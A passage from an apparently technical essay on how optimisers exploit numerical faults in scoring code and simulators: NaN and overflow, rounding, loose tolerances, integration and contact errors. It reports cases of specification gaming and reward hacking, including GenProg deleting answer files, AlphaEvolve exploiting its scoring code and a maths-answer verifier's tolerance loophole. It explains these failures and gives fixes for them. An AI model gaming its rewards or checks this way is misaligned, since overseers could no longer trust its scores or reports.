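A limit check in Java would catch the first two forces but miss the NaN, while the same check in C would miss all three. Taking the absolute value first may not help in the signed case, because the result, 2,147,483,648, is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer and usually wraps back to −2,147,483,648.

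Porting a simulator from one language to the other can therefore create or remove a fault even when the formula looks the same. Feldt's simulator was ported from C to Java. He then compiled the Java code back into C to speed it up for a later set of 435 controllers, described in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998). His published experiments ran on a Sun computer with a different type of processor, so the C results in the table illustrate the problem but do not establish what caused his fault. It is also unclear which version of the simulator he used in 1997.

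**Floating-point overflow in the middle of a formula.** Floating-point arithmetic can turn a large force into zero without any integers. Suppose a simulator models a brake whose force F rises with the pressure P and levels off at a maximum:

F = F_max × P / √(P² + K²)

Here K is a constant that sets how quickly the force levels off. When P is much larger than K, the fraction is almost 1 and the force is almost F_max. But if P is 10²⁰⁰, then P² is too large even for a 64-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. The square root is also infinity, and a finite number divided by infinity is zero, so the computed force is zero when it should be almost F_max. A formula like this would fit both halves of Lehman and colleagues' description, though there is no evidence that Feldt's simulator used one.

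If two forces both overflow and the code subtracts one from the other, the result is NaN ("not a number"). The check "force > limit" then raises no alarm, because the comparison is false for NaN. The NaN can also spread through the rest of the simulation and make an entire landing look perfect.

Suppose the force becomes NaN when the hook catches the cable. The simulator records the highest force so far, starting from zero, and replaces the record whenever the current force is greater. NaN is never greater, so the record stays at zero. The simulator then divides the force by the aircraft's mass to get the deceleration, which is also NaN, and the speed and position become NaN in the next step. A loop that runs while "speed > 0" now ends, as if the aircraft had come to rest. The test "position > 335" is false, so the aircraft appears to have stopped in time. The landing incurs no penalty for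 failing any requirement.

This route would explain both the zero force and the apparently successful stop, but it is a reconstruction. It would also depend on the scoring, because in some of his published runs Feldt added a small penalty for stopping away from the target distance. That penalty would have been NaN, and so would the program's total score.

### When the score itself is undefined

What happens to a program with a NaN score depends on how the search compares scores. In Feldt's 1999 settings, the algorithm held tournaments among five programs. A simple tournament implementation treats the first program as the current winner and replaces it whenever a later one has a lower penalty. Any less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program with a NaN score wins if it comes first and loses otherwise. It wins one tournament in five, the same rate as an average program, so the search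 neither favours the fault nor removes it.

Other code favours NaN scores. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, places NaN after every ordinary number when it sorts a list from lowest to highest. If a higher score is better and the algorithm takes its best candidates from the end of the list, it will select candidates with NaN scores first. NumPy's function for finding the position of the largest value also returns the position of a NaN if there is one.

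A related fault occurs when scoring code gives full marks because it has nothing to measure. Lehman and colleagues describe two examples from GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order, and GenProg's repaired version passed by always returning an empty list. In the other, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the code then gave it and the rest of its population perfect scores. Neither example involves a controller or an overflow, but a limit check that accepts NaN also treats a missing measurement as a success.

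Physical formulas can fail in a similar way at extreme inputs. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an evolutionary search scored by their energy model. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, and the model gave this impossible arrangement a very low energy. Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but many formulas for the forces between atoms divide by the distance between them and are undefined when that distance is zero. The physicists patched the model to rule out overlapping atoms, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

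Wraparound can also hide a high score. If the training software for Q*bert had rewarded each change in the game's five-digit counter without correcting for rollovers, the rewards in an episode would have added up to the final reading minus the first, and the blinking-platform trick would have earned a more or less arbitrary score below 100,000. The software must therefore have corrected for them.

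### Overflow and NaN in reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues collected only cases from digital evolution, so their anecdotes cannot show how often policies trained by reinforcement learning exploit such faults. What would happen if a policy reached one can still be worked out from the update rules.

In a policy-gradient method, a single NaN reward usually ruins the training run, because it passes through the return into the network's parameters. In GRPO, the NaN also spreads to other episodes: if one return in a group of 16 is NaN, the group average is NaN, and so are the advantages of all 16 episodes. An infinite return has much the same effect, because subtracting an infinite average from it gives NaN.

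Engineers notice a crash like this. The greater risk comes from code they add to keep training running. NumPy's `nan_to_num` function, for example, replaces NaN with zero by default. This is harmless if zero is a poor reward, but in many control tasks rewards are negative costs, so zero is the best possible reward. In Pendulum, the reward at each step lies between about −16.3 and 0. Replacing a NaN reward with zero would give the policy the maximum reward for a step that the simulator failed to compute.

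Limiting rewards to a fixed range can cause the same problem. In Python, a programmer might keep a reward r between −10 and 10 in either of these ways:

max(−10, min(10, r))

max(−10, min(r, 10))

The two lines give the same result for every ordinary number, but if r is NaN, the first gives 10 and the second gives −10. Python's min function keeps its first argument unless a later one is smaller, and comparisons with NaN are always false. A failed calculation can therefore receive either the highest or the lowest possible reward, depending on the order of the two arguments.

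Some environments end the episode when the simulator produces an invalid state, which can reward the policy for causing one. For example, a policy that loses 5 points per step scores −1,000 over a full 200-step episode, but only −100 if it makes the simulator fail at step 20, so training will favour the failure. Giving the policy the worst possible reward for every remaining step removes this incentive.

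Integer wraparound may be more dangerous in reinforcement learning than NaN, because the false reward is an ordinary number and nothing crashes. Python's built-in integers grow as needed, but the fixed-size integers in NumPy arrays wrap around silently. Camera images often store brightness as 8-bit integers from 0 to 255. Suppose a robot has to arrange objects to match a target photograph, and the scoring code squares the difference in brightness at each pixel without first converting to a larger format. A difference of 16 gives 256, which wraps around to 0, and the same happens for any multiple of 16. The robot could earn a perfect score for an image that is visibly wrong at every pixel, and the learning algorithm would reinforce whatever actions produced it.

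## Rounding, underflow and numerical tolerances

An overflow can turn a dangerous landing into a perfect score in a single step. Rounding errors are much smaller, at most about one part in 17 million for an ordinary 32-bit result, and engineers can usually ignore them. An optimiser can still exploit them by working with numbers so small that the errors are huge in comparison, by repeating one error thousands of times, or by using the full margin of error that a check allows.

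### Underflow as a means of computing

Jakob Foerster's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a neural network that relies on underflow to work.

A neural network usually alternates two kinds of operation. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, and an activation function then bends the result, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, two layers collapse into one:

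W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

On paper, a deep linear network can therefore do no more than a single linear layer.

Computer arithmetic breaks this rule near zero. The smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which Foerster calls min. The format can represent smaller numbers, called denormals, with fewer accurate digits, but some software replaces them with zero. TensorFlow, the library used in this experiment, did so after every operation except matrix multiplication. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. The true sum of 2.5 min, −1.6 min and 1 min is 1.9 min. Adding 2.5 min and −1.6 min first gives 0.9 min, which becomes zero, so the total is 1 min. Adding −1.6 min and 1 min first gives −0.6 min, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5 min.

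Foerster's network, which had three linear layers and about 670,000 parameters, classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The code divided the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the last layer's output by the same number, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the division turns any value between −0.5 and 0.5 into zero because the result is smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest positive normal number. Larger values keep their precision. A value of 0.3 therefore becomes zero, but two such values added before the division make 0.6, which does not. This lets a unit in the network respond to two features together but to neither alone, which a linear layer cannot do.

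With backpropagation, the standard training method, the linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images. With evolution strategies, it reached more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. OpenAI reports one figure for each condition and no spread over repeated runs, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of about 470 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

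Backpropagation misses the effect because it computes the gradient of the network's linear formula rather than of the arithmetic the program actually performs. The software has a rule for the derivative of each operation and multiplies these derivatives together. For division by 2¹²⁵, the rule gives a slope of 1/2¹²⁵ everywhere, although the computed result is zero for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5.

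Evolution strategies need no such rules, because the scores of the perturbed copies include every effect of the arithmetic. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) explains that this works even when the score jumps, because averaging over random perturbations turns the jump into a smooth slope. Suppose a score is 0 while a parameter θ is below 0.5, and 1 above that. At θ = 0.4 the derivative of the score is zero. But if the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of the copies land above 0.5, and increasing θ measurably raises the average score. At θ = 0, only about one copy in 3.5 million would cross the threshold, so in practice the method finds only jumps close to its current parameters.

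Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the environment's rewards without differentiating the simulator's code, so it can learn to exploit rounding in the simulator. It is less likely to exploit rounding inside the policy network, which it trains by backpropagation.

Foerster's network recognises digits, so it is not an implementation exploit, but its accuracy depends on a software setting. If TensorFlow had kept denormals, the rounding error would have been equivalent to less than 0.0000001 before the division, and the network would have been almost exactly linear. A controller that had learned to rely on denormals being rounded to zero could fail on another processor, even with the same code and parameters.

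Eight years later, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, which Foerster co-wrote, used saturation in a similar way. Its language model works entirely in integers and has no activation functions. The model's nonlinearity comes from 8-bit results saturating at the limits of their range. Each training update used up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies of the model. The model scored 3.40 bits per byte on test text, compared with 3.58 for a 32-bit model trained by backpropagation (lower is better). The two models have different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of saturation.

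Sarkar and colleagues also note that evolution strategies can train a model in the number format it will use once deployed. For an embedded controller, this would avoid the errors from compressing a 32-bit policy to 8 bits after training. But because the search would run on the 8-bit code, the policy could learn to exploit any faults in it.

Ordinary rounding can also make a linear formula nonlinear, without any underflow. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0 when x is 0.9 and 2 when x is 1.1, because the sum in brackets must round to an even number. *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), a technical report from the humorous conference SIGBOVIK, uses this kind of error to build neural networks, and *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) briefly explains the idea.

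Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network without activation functions outputs the target's value rounded to the nearest representable number. The proof covers arithmetic that keeps denormals, so changing TensorFlow's setting to keep them would not remove every opportunity for networks to exploit floating-point arithmetic. It does not show that training would find the networks it describes. Because floating-point arithmetic differs from real arithmetic, proofs about neural networks over the real numbers do not automatically hold for the software.

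### Rounding that adds up

Rounding errors often cancel out, because some are positive and others are negative. A policy can choose its actions so that the errors all have the same sign.

In a constructed example, a controller runs an electric heater, and the scoring code rounds the energy used at each step to the nearest 0.01 kWh, then deducts 0.30 points per kWh. A draw of 0.004 kWh rounds to zero, so a controller that draws that much at every step uses 40 kWh over 10,000 steps with no penalty. If the heat is worth 5 points in total, the intended return is 5 − 12 = −7, which is worse than the return of 0 from leaving the heater off. The implemented return is 5, so training will keep the heater on.

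Exploration noise helps reinforcement learning find this exploit. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 kWh. When the average draw is 0.005 kWh, about half the steps are rounded up and billed as 0.01 kWh. At 0.004 kWh about 16% of them are, and at 0.003 kWh only about 2%. The average bill falls much faster than the energy use, so ordinary updates lead the policy towards small, steady draws.

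Carrying the remainder from one step to the next removes the gain. If e_t is the energy drawn at step t, b_t the bill and r_t the remainder, the scoring code computes

b_t = round(e_t + r_{t−1})

r_t = e_t + r_{t−1} − b_t

where the function rounds to the nearest 0.01 kWh. For a steady draw of 0.004 kWh, the first five steps are as follows:

| Step | Energy drawn (kWh) | Remainder before | Bill (kWh) | Remainder after |
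|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 0.004 | −0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The controller has drawn 0.02 kWh and been billed for 0.02 kWh. The pattern then repeats, so the bill for 10,000 steps covers the full 40 kWh. No pattern of draws can leave more than 0.005 kWh unbilled, because the total bill always differs from the total energy by exactly the last remainder, which never exceeds that amount. Without the carry, a policy could leave almost that much unbilled at every step, or nearly 50 kWh in all. The code should count in whole watt-hours so that the remainder has no rounding error.

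Changing the direction of rounding is a poorer fix. Rounding down would make draws of 0.009 kWh free, while rounding up would bill the steady controller for 100 kWh instead of 40 and favour policies that draw the same energy in larger bursts. Random rounding works better. If the code bills a draw of 0.004 kWh as 0.01 with probability 0.4 and as zero otherwise, the average bill is correct. Over 10,000 steps, the total would typically be about 0.5 kWh too high or too low.

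Even if the code bills exact amounts, the running total can stop growing. A meter that adds 0.004 kWh per step and keeps its total in the standard 16-bit floating-point format would stick at 16 kWh after about 3,000 steps, and the remaining 7,000 steps would be free. Numerical programmers avoid this with compensated summation, which saves the part lost in each addition and adds it back in the next.

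Accumulated error can be dangerous even when no optimiser exploits it. Lafage (2024) lists the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery, in which 28 people died, as an example of a harmful numerical error.

### Conditions checked at sampled points

Many requirements apply everywhere or at all times, but a program usually tests them at a limited number of points. For example, the function cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them. A program that checks only whole numbers will report that the function is always positive. Averaging the function over the same points gives 1, although the true average is 0.

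The best evidence that an optimiser will find such gaps comes from mathematics rather than control. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites programs and scoring code ranks the results. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" observed when applying it to 67 mathematical problems. One cause was scoring code that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive, only at separate points. The paper mentions this loophole only in passing but describes two similar ones in more detail.

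In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. It could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. They would now restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, an approach that had worked on similar problems. A program can integrate a step function by adding up rectangles, which leaves no gaps between sample points.

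The other problem concerned graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some pairs. For every possible density of links, AlphaEvolve had to find the lowest possible density of triangles. It supplied 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart. The scoring code joined these points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The true curve consists of arches that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the arches as it could, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum. The researchers could recognise the error because mathematicians had already proved the minimum.

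The fix replaced guesses about the curve between the points with an upper bound. The true curve never falls, and its slope is never more than 3. Each graph therefore sets a ceiling that is flat to the left of its point and rises with a slope of 3 to the right. The new scoring code measured the area under all these ceilings, which cannot be smaller than the true area. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct solution.

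A similar bound could help enforce a physical limit. Suppose the scoring code for an aircraft brake reads the cable force 20 times a second, and the force cannot change faster than 400 kN per second. Between two readings, the force can rise above the higher reading by at most 400 × 0.05 / 2 = 10 kN. To enforce a limit of 360 kN, the code should reject any reading above 350 kN. If it checks the readings against 360 kN, a policy could learn to brake in pulses that exceed the limit between readings.

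In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues scored each candidate by sampling it at points around a circle, then checked the final results with more points. The extra points can expose a result that depends on the original spacing, but the gaps between them remain unchecked. The researchers were stricter with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest rigid object that can pass around the corners of a corridor. They divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84.

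### Tolerances

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3, so programs usually accept two numbers as equal if they are close enough. Engineers choose a tolerance to absorb errors that could fall on either side of the target, but an optimiser can raise the score by using all of it in one direction. If a motor may run at up to 150 °C with a tolerance of 1%, and a hotter motor does more work, training will favour running it at 151.5 °C all the time. The gain is roughly the tolerance in degrees multiplied by how much the score improves per degree.

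The safe tolerance depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touched all the others. Two cylinders touch when their centre lines are exactly 2 apart, and the scoring code summed the squared errors. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total to about 10⁻²³, and mathematicians had already proved that an exact solution exists. For eight, it could not get below 0.003. A program that accepted any total under 0.01 would have accepted eight cylinders that do not all touch.

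The researchers also guarded against nearly parallel cylinders. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them, so a small rounding error can become large when the angle is close to zero. They therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. In a problem about points in a plane, they gave the worst possible score to any arrangement with two points too close together or three almost in line. For another problem, they compared fast floating-point scoring code, which they call "leaky", with a slower version that used exact fractions.

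A tolerance can also make a requirement stricter. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, the scoring code required the stack's centre of mass to lie inside the edge by more than a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve's solution kept it inside by twice that tolerance. The researchers did accept tiny overlaps, totalling around 10⁻²⁰ or less, when they looked for spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, and there they could prove that an exact arrangement existed close to the approximate one.

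Relative tolerances, which grow with the number under test, carry a further risk. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four programs that check language models' answers to mathematical problems. Such programs also supply the reward when reinforcement learning trains these models. One of them accepted a numerical answer a if it was within one part in 10,000 of the correct answer g:

|a − g| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |g|

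An answer that is wrong by 1 passes this test whenever g is at least 10,000. The faulty program rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below this threshold and accepted all 206 at or above it. The other three programs accepted none. Across all sizes, the faulty program accepted 16% of off-by-one answers, but this average does not show the threshold. By the same formula, the program would accept an error of 100 in an answer of one million.

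Xin did not train any models for the audit, published in September 2026, so it shows only that a policy could exploit this loophole. A policy gains nothing from a wrong answer if the right one is equally easy to produce, but it would gain from estimating a large number instead of calculating it if estimates succeeded more often. Comparing whole numbers exactly would close the loophole.

The same code could easily appear in a physical controller, although neither AlphaEvolve's constructions nor these answer checkers involve one. NumPy's `isclose` function has a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Suppose a delivery robot's training software uses it to check whether the robot has reached its destination, and gives positions in metres north of the equator, as some map grids do. At about 45° north, this coordinate is around 5,000,000, so the function accepts an error of 50 metres. If the reward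 also favours short journeys, the robot will learn to stop up to 50 metres early. Near the equator, the same software would require much greater accuracy. A fixed tolerance in metres would make the test independent of the map's origin.

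## Time steps, integration error and simulated contact

A simulator calculates the position and speed of every body only once per time step, much as AlphaEvolve's scoring code evaluated functions only at sampled points. Each step introduces a small error. With some methods, these errors give moving bodies energy that no motor supplied, and a policy rewarded for speed can learn to use that energy to move faster.

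### How a simulator creates energy

Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. If x is its distance from the resting point and v is its velocity, the spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. (At ω = 10, the weight swings back and forth about 1.6 times a second.) Its energy per kilogram is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²)

which stays constant in exact physics.

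Explicit Euler integration, the simplest way to simulate the weight, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step of length h:

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

Putting these into the energy formula gives

E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel, leaving

E_new = (1 + ω²h²)E

The energy therefore grows at every step, however short the step is. With ω = 10 and h = 0.01 seconds, it grows by 1% per step, which multiplies it by about 2.7 every second. After ten seconds it is about 21,000 times its correct value.

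Semi-implicit Euler integration changes only the order of the calculation. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight:

v_new = v − hω²x

x_new = x + h·v_new

This method exactly conserves the quantity v² + ω²x² − hω²xv, which is close to twice the energy when ωh is small. At ωh = 0.1, the energy oscillates by about 5% around a fixed value without drifting. Once ωh reaches 2, the energy is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded, and above 2 this method also blows up.

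The table compares the two methods at a step of 0.01 seconds.

| Frequency ω (rad/s) | Explicit Euler: energy after 1 second (start = 1) | Semi-implicit Euler: highest energy ÷ lowest, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 4.9 billion | 1.67 |

Semi-implicit Euler needs no more computation than explicit Euler, and current reinforcement learning research uses it. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), for example, simulates a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah with two semi-implicit time steps of 0.025 seconds per action. At that step size, a frictionless oscillation would still grow without bound if its frequency were above 80 radians per second, or about 13 cycles per second.

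Friction can hide the energy that explicit Euler adds to an oscillation, so tests that use only slow motions can miss the error. If friction drains energy at a rate c per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − ch + ω²h² on average, where h is the time step and ω is the angular frequency. Energy therefore grows only when ω²h is greater than c. With c = 1 and h = 0.01, the two effects cancel exactly at ω = 10, but at ω = 20 the energy grows by a factor of about 19 in a second.

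This error changes smoothly with frequency, whereas an overflow is sudden. As movements get faster, they lose less energy to friction and eventually start to gain some, so both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the error through small improvements.

### Sims's swimming creatures

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks setting the torque at each joint. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first integrated motion with a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When Sims tried to evolve swimming, some creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly, which caused integration errors to accumulate and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

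The spring formula may explain why small parts worked best. For a spring of stiffness k and a weight of mass m, ω² = k/m, so explicit Euler with time step h adds energy at a rate of roughly kh/m. A part with a tenth of the mass gains energy ten times as fast. Sims's creatures were far more complicated than a weight on a spring, so the formula doesn't explain the size of the effect.

Sims patched the exploit, and the creatures then evolved swimming styles that obeyed the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the patch. A shorter time step reduces integration error, but a better integration method reduces it more for the same computing time. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method calculates the forces four times per step. With this method, the weight at ω = 10 and h = 0.01 loses about 1.4 millionths of its energy in a second. The explicit Euler method with steps of 0.0025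 seconds needs the same number of force calculations, but the weight's energy grows by 28% in a second.

### Bodies that overlap

Contact between solid bodies is harder to simulate. A body moving at speed v travels a distance vh in one step of length h, so it may be well inside the floor before the physics engine next checks for a collision. The engine then has to push it out. Many engines do this with a force proportional to the depth of the overlap, like that of a stiff spring.

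A real spring stores energy only by slowing the body that compresses it. A simulated body is still moving at full speed at the first time step in which it overlaps another object, so the contact spring starts with energy that didn't come from the body's motion. Whether the body keeps any of this extra energy depends on the timing of the steps during contact.

If a 1 kg foot lands at 1 metre per second on a floor with a stiffness of 15,000 newtons per metre, and gravity is ignored, exact physics has it leave at 1 metre per second. In a simulator that uses semi-implicit Euler with a step of 0.01 seconds, the speed at which it leaves depends on how far it overlaps the floor when contact is first detected. If the first overlap is 1 cm, the floor pushes back with 150 newtons, which changes the foot's velocity by 1.5 metres per second in one step, so the foot moves upwards at 0.5 metres per second.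 In the next step it is still 0.5 cm deep, so the floor adds another 0.75 metres per second, and the foot leaves at 1.25 metres per second with 56% more energy than it had on landing. If the first overlap is only 0.5 cm, the foot leaves at 0.875 metres per second with 23% less energy than it had on landing.

When feet land at random moments, the gains and losses partly offset each other. But a policy issues its commands in sync with the simulator's time steps, so it could learn a rhythm in which the feet land at moments that produce a gain.

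Other engines add a velocity that separates the bodies, for example enough to remove 20% of the overlap in one step. For an overlap of 1 cm and a step of 0.01 seconds, that is 0.2 metres per second. The body keeps this velocity unless the engine removes it afterwards.

Nick Cheney and colleagues used evolutionary search to design soft robots built from cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by basing its time step on the robot's size. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in shorter steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

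With a spring-like contact force, the simulator can erroneously add up to ½k(vh)² of energy at the first overlap, where k is the contact stiffness, v is the impact speed and h is the time step, so doubling the time step quadruples this limit. The search could make the simulator less accurate by choosing certain bodies, although it could not edit the simulator itself. A policy controlling a robot with a fixed body cannot do this unless the software sets the time step from something else that the policy controls.

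The team made three repairs. It raised the minimum size of a robot, which limited how long a time step the search could obtain, and it changed the time-step calculation to reduce how far cells sank into the ground. It also increased damping during ground contact, so that each contact absorbed more energy. Damping can hide a contact fault without removing it, and too much damping makes hard ground absorb energy as mud would.

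Some contact faults do not depend on a long time step. When Sims selected his creatures for jumping, they evolved to touch the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game *NERO*, which used evolutionary search to train robot soldiers while people played, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine. After they closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

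### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning has produced similar behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research. At each step, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Hiders learned to build shelters, and seekers learned to climb in over ramps. After about 110 million episodes, hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

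The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but after 380 million episodes the seekers learned to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every unused box before they built their shelter.

In reality, a person standing on a box cannot drag it across the floor by pulling on it, because the pull on the box and the reaction on the person cancel out. In the game, the move command applies an external force to the player, even when the player is not touching the ground. Grabbing the box attaches it to the player, so the force moves both. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but the software applied the force exactly as the designers had written it, and a shorter time step would not have prevented surfing. It is better described as a simplification the designers had not thought through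 than as an integration or contact error.

Ramp removal looks more like a true contact fault. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, until it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. A plausible explanation is that a simulated wall resists in proportion to the overlap, so a steady push can hold an object partly inside it. If the object gets far enough in, the shortest way out may be on the other side. The environment deducted 10 points from players who went too far outside the play area, but this penalty did not apply to ramps.

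Seekers also exploited ramps, launching themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. Neither account gives measurements or identifies the faulty calculation. OpenAI, which ran the experiments, says more generally that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

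In model-based reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied one such algorithm, PETS, in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. PETS trains several neural networks to predict the next state, tests many action sequences on them, and carries out the start of the best one. Experts usually choose its many settings, such as how far ahead to plan, by hand. The researchers instead used search algorithms, which chose settings based on the average return over the three most recent trials.

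In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that the tuned algorithm learned to cartwheel on HalfCheetah, a task that rewards running forwards. Cartwheeling was faster than running. The algorithm learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and to chain cartwheels together, gaining speed until the simulation failed. They quote a typical MuJoCo warning of a NaN, infinite or huge acceleration at 40.42 seconds, about four-fifths of the way through a 50-second episode (1,000 actions at 0.05 seconds each). They attribute the failure to a MuJoCo bug that caused numerical overflow.

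The cheetah was already cartwheeling at high speed when the overflow occurred, and neither account shows that the overflow raised the score. Cartwheels may be a legitimate way to cover ground quickly, in which case the designers rewarded speed when they wanted running. Integration or contact errors may also have supplied some of the speed, since both grow as motion gets faster, but the researchers do not report measuring the energy.

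The case also shows that a second optimiser can select for exploits. The tuning software searched for high-scoring versions of PETS, which itself searched for high-scoring actions. If one version in a hundred happens to exploit a fault, the tuning software will tend to keep it.

The learned model is another weak point in model-based learning. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who used an evolution strategy to train a controller entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, and even put out fireballs as they formed. These movements don't affect fireballs in the real game. PETS is somewhat better protected because it regularly carries out its plans in the environment and retrains its model on the results. But if that environment is a faulty physics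 engine, the model will also learn the engine's faults.

### The Open Ant

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that physical robots are protected from some of the most exploitative behaviours, because real bodies respond much more slowly than computers. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with a 1.2 kg four-legged robot and a MuJoCo simulation of it. In early experiments, reinforcement learning produced policies that jittered the simulated robot's feet by switching rapidly between extreme commands. The jitter moved the simulated robot forwards and earned high rewards, but the physical robot could not reproduce it.

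The researchers then tested the simulator directly by sending it high-frequency motor commands and watching whether the robot slid along the ground. They adjusted the two MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how damped contacts are until the sliding stopped. This test needs no trained policy, so a team can run it before training begins, but they have to recognize jitter as a possible problem first.

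They also found that the simulated motors responded too strongly to small errors in joint position, and added a time constant of 0.12 seconds to the motor model. If this works as a simple lag, a joint command that oscillates once a second keeps about 80% of its size, while one that oscillates ten times a second keeps about 13%. The change therefore stops jitter from helping the controller without interfering much with a normal walking rhythm.

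Lupu and colleagues mention these early experiments only briefly and don't report how fast the jittering robot moved. They do report how later policies transferred to the physical robot. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, without domain randomisation (varying the simulator's physics during training), and chose ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, but the fastest policy in simulation came only sixth. The exact order is uncertain because each policy had a single ten-minute run and the robot got tangled in its cable during some of them. Still, even with the jitter exploit gone, the fastest policy in simulation was probably not the best on the robot.

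In the same paper, two reinforcement learning algorithms trained the physical Ant to walk in about an hour without a simulator. This rules out simulator exploits, but an hour of trial and error is practical only because the robot is small, sturdy and easy to repair.

### Fluid solvers

Research on controlling airflow relies heavily on simulation because a policy learning by trial and error on real aircraft could crash them. A typical policy reads a few pressure sensors and adjusts small jets of air to reduce drag or stabilize the flow. The simulator, called a flow solver, divides the air into a grid of cells and calculates how the flow in each cell changes from one time step to the next.

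Many solvers err in the opposite direction from explicit Euler, by removing energy. First-order upwind, a simple scheme for carrying a disturbance downstream, smooths the flow as if the air had an extra viscosity of

½uΔx(1 − C)

where u is the flow speed, Δx is the width of a cell and C is the fraction of a cell that the flow crosses in one step. At 100 metres per second, with cells 1 mm wide and C = 0.5, the extra viscosity is 0.025 m²/s, about 1,700 times that of air. More accurate schemes add much less, but many fall back on something close to first-order upwind near a shock wave, where the pressure jumps abruptly.

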